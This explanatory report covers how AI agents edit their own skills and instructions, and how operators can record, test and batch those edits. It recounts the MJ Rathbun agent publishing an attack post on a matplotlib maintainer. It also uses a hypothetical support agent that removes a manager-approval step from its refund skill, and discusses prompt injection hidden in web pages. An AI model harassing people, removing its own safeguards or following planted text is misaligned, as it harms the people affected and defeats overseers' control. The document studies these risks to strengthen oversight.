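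The researchers also looked for changes that made a prompt contradict itself. One developer changed the number of lines of code to write at a time from 400 to 150, but left a request for the next 400 lines at the end of the prompt. A language model flagged 205 possible cases, and two researchers confirmed 15, or 1.2% of all the changes. They didn't check the changes the model hadn't flagged, so the true number may be higher. When the researchers tried to run prompts before and after a change, they found usable tests or example inputs in only 7 of 101 projects.

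*Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,387 instruction files for coding agents, such as AGENTS.md and Claude Code's CLAUDE.md, from a sample of 1,000 repositories. Among the more popular repositories that had such files, 42.2% kept them in more than one format, usually because different agents read different files. The study compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic and found that 62 (16.1%) would lead agents to act differently. For example, in the location-tracking app Dawarich, AGENTS.md specifies one program for checking code formatting and CLAUDE.md specifies another.

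None of the 62 pairs was flatly contradictory, and half of all the pairs applied to different parts of a project, so some of the differences may be deliberate. But a team that switches coding agents may also switch instructions without noticing, so the manifest should name the instruction file the agent reads.

Many of these files rarely change. Shanto and colleagues found only one recorded change for 40.4% of the 448 files whose history they traced. But their records came from changes that coding agents submitted, so they would not include edits that people made directly.

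Skills tend to change in bursts. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traced 84,200 skills through 750,898 commits on GitHub. After their creation, 58.5% of the skills changed fewer than five times and 4% changed more than 20 times. When a skill changed again, it did so within a week 83.1% of the time. The study included only skills with more than three commits, so a typical skill probably changes less than these figures suggest.

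### Pinning or taking the latest version

Pinning keeps a tested release set unchanged, but it also keeps out improvements. If the writer of a shared skill fixes a mistake two days after the support company pins the skill, the company's agent keeps making that mistake. Automatic updates would deliver the fix, along with any new mistakes the writer has introduced.

Even updates meant to make a skill safer often have no measurable effect. Huang and colleagues ran two security scanners on skills before and after 876 commits meant to improve security. One scanner gave fewer serious warnings after 15.2% of the commits and more after 12.5%, while the other gave fewer after 10.8% and more after 7.3%. The scanners may miss real improvements, but these results give an operator little reason to accept a new version untested just because its writer calls it a security fix.

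The larger drawback of pinning a model is that providers eventually shut old versions down. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub for commits that moved a program off a retired model or service and estimated that 82% came after the shutdown date. Not all of these programs had broken. In a hand-checked sample of the late moves, 40% were repairs to a working product and 45% were planned changes that mentioned no failure.

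Longer notice seems to help teams migrate before a shutdown. About 89% of moves away from retired Anthropic models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, came after shutdown, compared with 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice. However, replacing the API took more rewriting, which may also have encouraged teams to plan ahead. Only 4.5% of the commit messages in Kim's data mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, so many teams may have changed models without testing the replacement.

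Changing only the model name may not be enough either. Kim found that some replacement models rejected settings the old ones had accepted, including temperatures other than the default. The `temperature: 0.5` line in release 41 could therefore stop the agent from running with a newer model.

For an agent that pays out money, pinning is the better choice, provided someone is responsible for updating the pinned versions. The support company can run release 41 in production, test the newest model and skills against the same suite each week, and adopt them as release 42 when they pass. It should also add the model's retirement date to the manifest. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for public models, so a monthly check leaves at least 29 days to test a replacement. OpenAI may give as little as two weeks' notice for preview models, so a monthly check could come after the shutdown. Once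 the provider shuts down the model in release 41, the company can't return to that release, even if it has kept every file.

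## Recording where each change came from

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Shambaugh had rejected a code change the agent had proposed. The agent ran on OpenClaw and took its personality from a SOUL.md file, which its operator later made public. The file included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The operator didn't know when either line had been added or changed.

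### The MJ Rathbun case

An account on GitHub, the website that hosts matplotlib's code, proposed a small speed improvement to the project. Shambaugh closed the proposal because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and the account replied with a link to a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice. It later posted an apology. In his series of posts *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh charted the account's activity and found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the post about him eight hours in. Since no person keeps those hours, a program was almost certainly doing the work, but the chart can't show what instructions the program had. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out at the time that an owner could easily prompt an agent to behave like this while staying in full control.

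The account of the operator's role comes from the operator, who is anonymous. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward in mid-February, called the agent a "social experiment", and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The operator also said that the agent had switched between models from several companies. The operator supplied the SOUL.md file too. The agent's blog had a matching copy without the last several lines, but the operator could post to that blog.

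OpenClaw's standard SOUL.md includes an invitation for the agent to update the file, so either the agent or its operator could have written the two lines. Shambaugh thought "Your a scientific programming God!" looked like a person's mistake, while other lines read like a model's prose. The file also includes an instruction to tell the user about any change to it, which makes it a little less likely that the operator missed any edits. But the operator said the agent had spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could have picked things up there. Shambaugh gave a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an agent. Within the 75%, he didn't estimate how likely it was that the operator wrote the file or that the agent had edited it, but he suspected a mixture.

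It is probably too late to get a better answer. Shambaugh had publicly asked to see the history of the SOUL.md file before the operator came forward. But according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*, the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, "rendering internal structure unrecoverable". The deleted disk may well have held the answer. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) presents a tool that merges an OpenClaw installation's logs, session transcripts and configuration changes into a single timeline. If the agent itself had added "Don't stand down", a transcript would probably have contained the command it used.

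Shambaugh thinks the exact scenario doesn't matter much to the public, because personalised harassment is now easy either way. An operator still needs to know who wrote the line, because the repair depends on it. If a person wrote it, that person can delete it and no further repair is needed. If the agent wrote it after reading other agents' posts, it may write something similar again unless the operator cuts off the source or locks the file.

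### A record for the refund edit

A *provenance record* is an entry that links a self-edit to its author, the session that caused it and the inputs the agent had seen. Here is one for the invented support agent, which removed the manager's approval from its refund skill:

| Field | Entry for the refund edit | What an operator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Support agent, during a conversation | Separate the agent's edits from people's |
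| Action | Patch to step 3 of the refund skill | Find every edit to that step |
| Hashes before and after | 3f9a... and 71c4... | Identify the exact texts |
| Session | 1187, on 24 November 2026 | Open the right log |
| Triggering evidence | Messages 14, 22 and 31, in which a manager approves refunds of $120, $150 and $180 | Check whether the evidence supports the edit |
| Model version | example-model-2026-09-14 | Find other edits by the same model |
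| Untrusted inputs read | Three customers' messages, one web page about kettle faults | Look for text that an attacker may have planted |
| Approver | None | See that nobody accepted the change |

The evidence and approver fields have to be separate, because a person can appear in the evidence for a change without having approved it. For example, a manager might be cited in the evidence for a new refund limit but never have seen the edit. A commit message such as "Update refund limit after manager approval" would then be almost true, but anyone who read it a month later would think the manager had approved the edit.

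Rejected edits should have records too. If a manager rejects the refund edit on Tuesday and there is no record of it, a background review on Friday could find the same three approvals and propose the same edit again. *SkillHone* (2026), a system for improving skills over many sessions, stores a decision record for each step, containing a diagnosis of the problem, the proposed revision, the evidence from evaluating it (with sensitive parts removed) and the outcome, which can be a rejection or a postponement.

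Linking edits to the tasks that prompted them can also expose edits that don't work. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) had agents learn skills for desktop programs and kept provenance records throughout. In the image editor GIMP, the system accepted repeated revisions to some skills, but the agent still failed the task that had prompted them. In a version history without those links, each revision might look like progress.

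### What Hermes Agent writes down

Hermes Agent keeps part of this record by default. It adds an entry to its ledger whenever the agent's skill tool, the background maintenance or a person's command changes a skill. The entry records the actor as "agent" for an edit during a conversation, "curator" for background work and "user" for a command. It also records the action, such as patch, delete or archive, and the path and hash of each file before and after. Hermes stores file contents under their hashes, so entries involving the same unchanged file share one copy of it. An operator can undo a single entry because the old contents are still stored.

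The evidence field is less detailed. Nous Research lists only the session ID, when there is one, and some details about deletions, such as which skill absorbed the deleted one. The documented fields don't include the model version, the inputs or an approver. For the refund edit, an operator would get both texts and probably the session, but would have to find the three approvals in the session log. The ledger also covers only skills, so it would not have shown who wrote a line of SOUL.md. An operator who cares about that file should keep it in Git.

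If Hermes can't write a ledger entry, the edit goes ahead anyway, so a full disk or a damaged log doesn't stop the agent from learning. Nous Research calls this "telemetry, never a gate". The history will then be missing an entry, though the hashes can reveal some of these gaps. Suppose the refund skill's last entry ends with hash 3f9a, the entry for the next edit fails to save, and the next saved entry begins with 71c4. The mismatch proves that the skill changed in between, but not who changed it or why. An edit someone made in an ordinary text editor would leave the same kind of gap.

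This choice is reasonable for a personal assistant but wrong for an agent that pays out money. If the support company blocked every edit it couldn't log, at worst the agent would keep using last week's refund skill until somebody freed up disk space.

Hermes also limits the ledger's size, to 5 MB by default. When the file exceeds that, Hermes first removes duplicated detail and then drops the oldest entries. If an entry takes 2 KB, the ledger holds about 2,600 of them, or roughly four months of entries at 20 edits a day. If nobody notices a bad edit for six months, its record could already be gone. Operators can set the limit to zero to keep everything.

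A separate Hermes file has a field named `created_by`, which Hermes uses to decide whether automatic maintenance may archive a skill. Nous Research warns that the field is a policy flag, not a record of authorship. A skill that the agent writes during a conversation gets the value "learn", and a skill that its background review creates gets "agent". Hermes also writes "agent" when an operator hands an older skill over to the maintenance system, even if a person wrote it. Anyone who relied on this field to investigate a bad skill could blame the wrong author.

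Nous Research also decided not to guess who wrote a skill that has no marker. The agent clearly maintains a skill it has patched thousands of times, but a person may still have written it, since Hermes edits people's skills all the time. In the documentation's example of a large collection, 112 skills have no marker, and 34 of those were created before the marker field existed. Nobody can tell from the record who wrote them, which is a good reason to start recording authorship before there is anything to investigate.

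### Letting only attributed successes change a skill

A system can also use a record of evidence to filter changes. *SKILLSVOTE* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that changes a skill only when it can trace a success to something new and reusable that the agent did.

After each run, SkillsVote splits the session into subtasks, each with one objective, one main source of evidence about whether it worked, and at most one skill. It records whether each subtask has feedback from the environment (such as a passing test), a person's judgement, or no evidence. It then attributes each success to following a skill or to the agent's own exploration, and each failure to the skill, the agent, the environment or the test. Finally, it extracts anything reusable, such as a missing step or a way to recover from an error, and discards task-specific details.

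In SkillsVote, only subtasks that succeeded and contain a reusable discovery can lead to an edit. SkillsVote groups the subtasks that support the same change, then makes the smallest edit that fits, creates a new skill, or does nothing. It keeps failures for diagnosis, but they can't change a skill by themselves.

Under this rule, the refund edit should fail. In each subtask, the agent asked a manager, the manager agreed, and the refund went through, so the subtask succeeded because the agent followed the existing third step, not because it discovered anything. This result depends on correct attribution. If the system had classed "managers approve these requests" as a discovery, it would have counted the three approvals as three pieces of support for one edit.

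Liu and colleagues tested the system on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks, and on 731 software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro. Each method started with an empty library and learned as it went. They compared SkillsVote with ReasoningBank, which stores broader lessons from past runs, and skill-creator, which turns finished runs into skills without the attribution step. The figures are percentages of tasks solved:

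| Test and model | No skills | SkillsVote | ReasoningBank | skill-creator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.2 | 51.1 | 53.7 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.4 mini | 51.7 | 52.8 | 50.6 | 47.6 |
| Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.5 | 79.8 | 80.7 | 77.7 | 78.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 47.6 | 50.3 | 47.7 | 48.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.4 mini | 46.9 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 49.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 59.6 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

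The gains from SkillsVote are small. On Terminal-Bench, a gain of 0.9 points is less than one task. Still, SkillsVote beat the agent without skills in all six comparisons. The probability of that happening by luck would be 1 in 64 if the comparisons were independent, but they share tasks, so they aren't fully independent. The GPT-5.5 result may be more useful. An agent that is already good has more to lose from a badly supported lesson, and with GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models, both of the other methods made the agent worse on both tests.

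The rule doesn't account for all of the improvement, because SkillsVote also has a separate agent choose which skills to show before each task. On Terminal-Bench's 30 hard tasks, showing the library directly produced gains of 3.3 points and losses of 6.7. With the selection step, both were 6.0 points. So some skills that passed the filter still did harm when shown at the wrong moment. Even the full system lowered GPT-5.2's score on the hard tasks from 40.7% to 34.0%.

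### Why the log is better evidence than the agent's explanation

If operators asked the agent next week why it made the refund rule edit, it would have only the stored text to go on, and it would give a plausible reason whether or not that was the real one. An explanation written at the time of the edit is somewhat better, but it is still output from the same model, and a mistaken or manipulated agent will tend to give a mistaken or manipulated reason.

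The Rathbun agent shows how poor such accounts can be. In one comment, it said its deployment and instructions came from "MJ (crabby-rathbun)", which was its own account name. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and gave it little weight. The agent also wrote of its SOUL.md, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me."

A session log lists the messages that arrived, the files the agent opened and the commands it ran. The program running the agent writes the log as these events happen, so the record doesn't depend on the agent's own account of what it did, provided the agent can't edit it. *Learning by Doing* (2026), which describes a skill-building product from the company Zep, similarly separates self-reports from independent evidence when judging outcomes. It grades the evidence that a task succeeded as none, self-reported by the agent, or independent, and doesn't count an agent's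 reflection on its own work as verification.

In the refund case, the agent might explain, "Managers approve refunds over $100." The log contains only three approvals, for three particular orders, all by one manager in one conversation. The explanation is worth keeping because a reviewer can compare it with the log and see how far the agent generalized beyond its evidence.

The log shows what the agent had read before the edit, but not which part of it led to the edit. Session 1187 also included a web page about kettle faults. If that page contained hidden text telling refund agents to stop asking managers, the log would show two possible causes. The operator could rerun the session several times without the page and see whether the agent still removes the approval step. *EVISKILL* (2026) builds a related check into the editing process. Each edit links to cards that hold a proposed correction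 and the evidence for it from the run. The system uses replays to verify and refine edits, then runs a broader test to decide whether to keep them.

### Finding every edit that came from one web page

Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* cites a warning from the security company Palo Alto Networks that persistent memory makes prompt injection worse, because malicious text no longer has to take effect immediately. It can sit in an agent's notes for weeks before it takes effect, and by then the agent may have copied the idea into other files.

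Suppose the kettle page did contain hidden instructions. On Tuesday the agent removes the manager's approval from its refund skill. On Wednesday another session loads that skill, notices that the complaints skill still mentions managers, and edits it to match. On Thursday a background agent adds a tidy summary of both to the notes on regular customers. Searching the files for the page's address finds nothing, because none of the edits mentions it. With provenance records an operator can follow the trail:

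1. Find every session that read the page.
2. List the edits those sessions made after reading it.
3. Find every later session that loaded the edited text, and list the edits it went on to make.
4. Repeat step 3 until no new edits turn up.

This finds all three edits, but it also finds unrelated ones, because it lists every edit the page could have influenced. The agent runs its refund skill 40 times a day, so within a day 40 sessions have loaded the suspect text. If one of them corrected the spelling of "receipt" in another skill, that correction goes on the list. If the bad text got into a notes file that the agent reads at the start of every session, the list includes every later edit, and the operator might do better to go back to the state before Tuesday and re-examine the few edits worth keeping.

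The method needs complete logs of what each session loaded, including skills and memory, as well as what it wrote. It also helps to save a copy of each outside page, or at least its hash, because pages change and an attacker's site can show a person something different from what it showed the agent.

### What the records cost

Storage is the smaller problem. If each session log is 200 KB (about 50,000 tokens of text), 40 runs a day produce 8 MB, or roughly 3 GB a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Agents that take screenshots need much more space.

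Privacy is a harder problem, because the support agent's logs hold customers' names, addresses and complaints, and often things that customers mentioned only in passing. The tool in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* can reconstruct whole conversations from an OpenClaw installation. Investigators need to do this, but an intruder who copied the same files could do it too. A customer may also ask the company to delete the conversation that explains an edit.

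The company can reduce the conflict by keeping personal data out of the provenance record. The entry for the refund edit needs message numbers and a sentence such as "a manager approved three refunds over $100", but not the customers' words. The company can then delete the session log after, say, 90 days and still know which agent made the edit, which model it used and what kind of input it had read, though it can no longer check the evidence. Replacing a phone number with its hash isn't enough, since anyone can hash every possible phone number and look for the match.

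The company also doesn't have to keep every session's log for the same length of time. At 40 runs a day it handles 1,200 in 30 days, and perhaps ten of them change a skill. It could keep those ten logs, with names and addresses removed, for as long as the resulting text is in use, and delete the other 1,190 on the normal schedule. This would miss a poisoned page that an ordinary session read and passed on through a reply or a ticket instead of an edit. To catch that, the company would need to keep a list of the pages and files each session opened. The list takes little space and reveals little about customers if it leaves out their own messages and file names.

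## Learning during use or in separate batches

Agents can learn from session logs during use or in batches. In *live learning*, an agent's self-edits take effect while it is in service, with no separate release step. For example, the agent may draw a lesson from a conversation within a minute of its end. In *batched learning*, a separate process prepares self-edits together from past sessions, such as a week of logs, and an operator or an automatic check later adopts them as a unit.

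### OpenClaw's background review

OpenClaw learns during use by default. Its background review starts after ten model calls and 30 seconds of inactivity. It counts calls across a session, so several short exchanges can trigger it as easily as one long task. Scheduled jobs and turns that ended in an error from the model's provider don't count. Turns that the user interrupted do count, since the user may have stepped in because the agent was doing the job wrong.

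The reviewer can use only the skill-editing tool, and it has to open a skill before changing it. To archive a skill, it must give a reason or name the replacement. In September 2026, OpenClaw's reviewer still used ordinary file and shell tools and kept no automatic copy of what it overwrote. OpenClaw now saves the previous version at every change and shows an undo button in the chat.

Three things count as evidence for a change: the user corrected how the agent was working, the agent found a working approach only after experimenting, or a learned skill turned out to have a mistake, a gap or an out-of-date step. The user must also be likely to ask for that kind of task again. The reviewer is meant to ignore temporary failures, guesses and personal facts. The reviewer makes at most one change per review.

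Under these rules, the review should leave the support agent's refund skill alone. The manager approved three refunds but never corrected the agent's method, and the third step was neither wrong nor outdated. But the reviewer is the same model that held the conversation, so if it mistook three approvals for a new policy the first time, it may do so again. The refund edit would also make a review less likely, because when the agent changes a learned skill during a conversation, OpenClaw treats the lesson as already saved and resets the count to zero.

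### Anthropic's dreams

Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a batch process for Managed Agents, called a dream. The operator picks a model, an existing memory store and 1 to 100 past sessions. The service copies the store, and in the copy the model merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds patterns it finds in the sessions. The original stays unchanged. This usually takes a few minutes to a few hours. The operator can read the copy and attach it to future sessions, or delete it. If a dream fails halfway, the partial result stays in the copy, where the operator can inspect it.

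Dreams are still a research preview. Anthropic says in *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) that they can find patterns a single agent can't see, such as mistakes that recur across sessions. It also reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests by Harvey, which makes AI for legal work. A sixfold rise is possible only from a starting rate below 17%, so the result is little evidence about agents that already work well. Operators can let dreaming update memory automatically. The learning is then still batched, but nobody checks it before use.

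An agent that uses dreams still does some of its learning during use, because it writes to its memory store during sessions. Suppose the support agent keeps its refund rules there and mistakenly adds "Refunds over $100 are approved" on Tuesday. Anthropic says that dreams replace contradicted entries with the latest value, so Friday's dream might keep the mistake and drop the original rule. An operator can avoid this by attaching the store as read-only. The agent then leaves only transcripts, and dreams extract the lessons from those. At 40 refund runs a day, with one run per session, a dream's 100 sessions cover two and a half days, so a week would take three dreams.

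### SkillClaw's nightly updates

*SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that pools experience from many users. During the day, it collects their agents' sessions and groups them by the skill the agent used. An editing agent then compares sessions in which a skill worked with those in which it failed. It can refine the skill, create a new one or do nothing, and is instructed to prefer targeted edits to rewrites. At night, the system runs the old and new versions on tasks from that day on users' idle machines, and a model compares the outcomes. If the new version does better, every user gets it the next day.

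The researchers simulated eight users over six days with the model Qwen3-Max, on tasks from a benchmark called WildClawBench. They reported results for four kinds of task:

| Task category | Score on day 1 | Score on day 6 | Nights with new skill text | Nights it passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.0% | 60.3% | 3 | 1 |
| Search and retrieval | 22.7% | 34.6% | 5 | 1 |
| Creative work | 11.6% | 21.8% | 6 | 1 |
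| Safety | 24.0% | 32.0% | 5 | 3 |

Some of these gains probably didn't come from better skills. The whole safety gain appeared on day 5, after a night when the system had only retested the skills it already had. Search gained 4.6 of its 11.8 points on day 4, also after a night of only retesting. The published scores also carry the best result forward, so an unlucky day couldn't lower them. The jumps in social and creative tasks on day 2 are better evidence that skills improved, because each followed a new skill.

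Ma and colleagues argue that the shared skills can't get worse because only improvements pass the nightly test, but this depends on how accurately the test identifies improvements. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that learned to trade in partly simulated markets. The tests agents ran before accepting an edit agreed with results on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time. Stricter acceptance rules cut the rate of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2% but raised the rate of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%.

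An edit that removes a safeguard can also pass a test of task success. The rewritten refund skill gets customers their money sooner and in fewer steps, so a model comparing the two versions might well rate it higher. Shao and colleagues found a related problem in a coding agent that had learned strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. With those strategies in its context window, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%.

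### How much evidence a lesson has

The three systems differ in how soon a lesson helps, what it rests on and what happens if it is wrong:

| | OpenClaw's review | Anthropic's dreams | SkillClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a lesson takes effect | The next session that loads the skill | When the operator attaches the new store | The next day |
| Evidence behind it | One conversation | Up to 100 sessions | A day's sessions from all users |
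| Runs exposed to a bad edit | Every run until someone notices | None, if the operator reads and rejects it | None if the nightly test rejects it, otherwise every user's runs |
| What there is to read | One small change | A whole reorganised store | Edits to one or more skills |

A single conversation can support more than one lesson. *Hippo* (2026), which proposes a memory system for agents, notes that one failed attempt may reflect a bad strategy or a good plan carried out badly. The system therefore draws lessons from several attempts at the same task.

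Successes can mislead in the same way. Suppose managers refuse one large refund in ten. They would approve three in a row 73% of the time (0.9<sup>3</sup>), so three approvals are almost no evidence about whether managers ever refuse. They would approve all 28 large refunds in a week only 5% of the time (0.9<sup>28</sup>). A weekly batch would therefore probably contain a refusal, which is good evidence against removing the approval requirement.

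But waiting for more evidence may make an agent slower to drop an old rule. Lin and colleagues compared a memory that drew rules from single episodes with one that used a rule only after several episodes had supported it. On new tasks similar to those already seen, the single-episode memory scored 0.46 points below an agent with no memory, and the multi-episode memory scored 0.04 below. When the researchers changed how the market worked, the single-episode memory improved by 0.72 points after two updates, while the multi-episode memory lost 0.18. None of the results on adapting to a change was statistically significant, so this trade-off is plausible but not established.

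### Damage from repeated rewriting

Live learning can also degrade the stored lessons, because the model keeps rewriting its summaries. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles that it had already solved without memory. When the model wrote its lessons from all the solutions in one pass, it still solved every puzzle. When it updated its lessons after each puzzle, it solved 52.6% of them by the tenth round.

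The true effect is probably smaller, since the researchers had picked puzzles that the model got right. They also ran a larger test of 33 puzzles ten times. Without memory, the model solved 58.5% of them on an average attempt. After ten rounds of updates it solved 38.5%, so notes based on correct solutions still lowered its score by 20 points.

Zhang and colleagues then restricted what each update could do. Rewriting notes in place was the most damaging step. Accuracy was 43.2% when the model could rewrite old notes, 64.0% when it could only add and delete them, and 76.6% when it skipped the summaries and read the original records.

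*Trace2Skill* (2026) found a smaller advantage for batches on spreadsheet tasks. Merging the lessons from all runs at once gave a pass rate of 65.8%, compared with 61.8% for editing the skill after every run and 59.0% after every four. Merging took about three minutes, compared with 60 for editing after every run and 15 for editing after every four. With a smaller model, the differences were slight and didn't all favour merging.

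Batches can cause this damage too, if each one rewrites the previous one's output. An operator who runs a dream every week and always adopts the result puts the same notes through 52 rewrites a year. It is safer to keep the original sessions, as far as privacy rules allow, and sometimes rebuild the notes from them.

### How many runs a bad edit reaches

The number of runs a bad edit affects is the runs per day, times the share in which the edit matters, times the days until someone notices. The support agent does 40 runs a day, and a tenth of them involve refunds above $100, which need a manager's approval. If the agent removes that approval step during use and nobody notices for seven days, it issues 40 × 0.1 × 7 = 28 unapproved refunds. At an average of $150, they total $4,200, though managers would have approved many of them. If the same edit arrives in a batch and a manager rejects it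 before adoption, the agent issues no unapproved refunds.

How quickly someone notices a bad edit matters as much as whether the agent learns live or in batches. If a manager sees a live edit and undoes it the same day, the agent issues at most four unapproved refunds, worth $600. If the manager misses the edit in a batch, the agent issues 28 in the first week after adoption, the same number as with an unnoticed live edit. If the reviewer catches half of such edits, the average for a batched edit is 14 in that week.

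Sharing skills between agents multiplies the damage from a bad edit. If eight branches of the company each run an equally busy agent, and all receive the bad edit overnight, they issue 224 unapproved refunds in a week, worth $33,600. A system that distributes skills as widely as SkillClaw therefore needs a much better check on edits than an assistant that edits only its own skills.

### The case against batches

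Batches delay good corrections as well as bad ones. If the company's returns warehouse moves on Monday and the refund skill still gives the old address, an agent that learns live could fix the skill as soon as a colleague points out the mistake. With a weekly batch, up to 280 runs could give customers the wrong address, and with a nightly one up to 40. Someone should therefore be able to correct a skill by hand between batches. The operator has to do this by editing the store directly, because Anthropic warns that instructing a dream to change a particular sentence generally has no effect.

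Adopting a batch can also lose recent work. If the agent saves a note after a dream has copied the store, the note is missing from the new store unless the operator carries it over.

A large batch is also harder to read. The live refund edit makes a two-line diff, whereas a dream may reorganise the whole store. *Auto-Dreamer* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write a fresh replacement for part of an agent's memory. Anything the model leaves out of the replacement is no longer used. On a set of simulated science tasks, this gave a success rate of 41.1%, 7 points above the best alternative, with a memory one-twelfth the size. But the training favoured notes that helped agents complete tasks. A spending limit rarely helps an agent complete a refund, so a model trained this way could learn to leave it out.

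Reviewers can also miss a large change when it is made through small edits. Suppose an agent raises its approval limit from $100 to $120 on Monday, to $150 on Wednesday and to $200 on Friday. Each diff looks modest on its own, but a weekly diff would show that the limit had doubled. Anyone who reviews live edits should compare the current text with the last version a person approved, not just with the previous version.

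### Live notes with batched skills

Many systems combine the two. Google's *Auto Memory* describes an experimental feature of Gemini CLI, a coding agent. When a user explicitly asks the agent to remember something, it can save it immediately, but lessons inferred from past sessions need the user's approval. A background agent looks for these lessons in sessions that contain at least ten user messages and have been idle for three hours. It puts its drafts in an inbox, where the user accepts or discards each one. The background agent can't directly edit active memory, settings or the project's shared instructions. Under this rule, the refund edit would wait in the inbox because the agent inferred it and no manager had stated it.

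Other designs separate quick note-taking from later rewriting. The system that Ye and colleagues built adds the agent's notes from each session straight to memory, with links to the original records, and merges notes only after several sessions. *All-Mem* (2026) also waits until the agent is offline to merge and split notes, and keeps the original evidence. Both designs give the agent new information quickly without rewriting old notes after every task.

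The support company could sensibly divide changes by how many people a mistake would affect. The agent could save live notes about one manager's preferences, such as wanting the order number first, and load them only in that manager's conversations. The shared refund skill would change only through a reviewed weekly batch, apart from urgent corrections by a person. A live note that this manager approves everything could still do harm, but if five managers share the work equally, it would let through five or six refunds in a week instead of 28. To stop those as well, the company needs a limit outside the text the agent reads. Anthropic makes this point about its coding agent, Claude Code, which treats people's instructions and its own notes as context, not as enforced rules. To block an action whatever the model decides, the operator has to add a *hook*, a check that the program runs before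 the agent uses a tool.

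## Testing an edit, and why one line can change so much

On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added two sentences about length to the system prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code. It removed them four days later because they had made the agent worse at coding. People had written those sentences and tested them for weeks, which is far more testing than most self-edits get.

### The length limit in Claude Code

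Anthropic was preparing to release Opus 4.7, a model that wrote more than its predecessor. The extra text helped on hard problems but used more tokens. To shorten it, staff added a prompt instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep final answers under about 100 words unless the task needed more. According to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions, and Anthropic released the new prompt with the model.

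Staff were already investigating complaints that Claude Code had got worse. They ran *ablations*, removing lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, and used a broader set of evaluations than before. On one evaluation, the length limit had lowered scores by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the limit in its 20 April release. Anthropic didn't say how many tasks that evaluation contained or how much its scores normally vary. If you run enough evaluations, one will show a drop by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation when two models show the same drop.

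Two unrelated faults had made the complaints hard to interpret. On 4 March Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. On 26 March it had introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for an hour. It fixed these on 7 and 10 April, so neither was active when the length limit came out. But the three changes affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a general decline. A complaint made on 17 April followed six weeks of similar ones. At first, Anthropic couldn't distinguish the reports from the usual variation in user feedback, and neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

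The company promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the system prompt, and to continue testing the effect of each line. Instructions meant for one model should reach only that model. Any change that might make the agent less capable will get a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual release. More staff will use exactly the version that customers have.

### Why a short line has wide effects

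The program around an agent sends the system prompt to the model with every request, as *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) explains in describing a small research agent. On a 50-step task, the model therefore reads the length limit 50 times. The text it writes at each step also stays in the context window, so a 25-word limit shortens the notes that later steps depend on. These shorter notes are a plausible reason the limit hurt coding, though Anthropic hasn't explained the cause. The bug that deleted earlier reasoning made the agent forgetful and repetitive.

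Small differences early in a task can decide how it ends. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compares two runs of the same model on the same software repair. The first 93 tokens were identical, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole folder and fixed the bug. The prompt was the same in both runs, but an edit that makes one opening a little more likely could change results in the same way.

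Errors also accumulate. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, the agent must get every step right, and each step succeeds independently with probability p. The agent then completes the task with probability p<sup>50</sup>. If p falls from 98% to 97%, the chance of completing the task falls from 36% to 22%.

The same arithmetic shows how hard a small loss is to see. An agent that completes 80% of these tasks gets about 99.55% of its steps right, and one that completes 77% gets about 99.48% right. The difference is one extra bad step in roughly 1,300. Someone who reads a few session logs from before and after the edit will probably not notice it. Real agents catch and repair some of their mistakes, so the link between step accuracy and task completion is less exact than this calculation implies.

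Instructions also interact. Anthropic reported that the length limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, and removing one line at a time can miss such combinations. Suppose the support agent's system prompt includes "Large refunds need a manager's approval", and its refund skill has the original third step about refunds over $100. If a tester removes either line, the agent still asks a manager because of the other one. Both lines therefore look unnecessary, but deleting both removes the safeguard. A set of 20 lines has over a million combinations, too many to test, but a tester can at least remove all the lines on one subject together.

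Many teams don't know why particular lines are in their agent's instructions. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) analysed the starting instructions in 1,886 releases of five coding agents and found that developers often changed them without documenting a reason. Companies that build on such an agent inherit these changes with each update, even if they keep the same model and skills.

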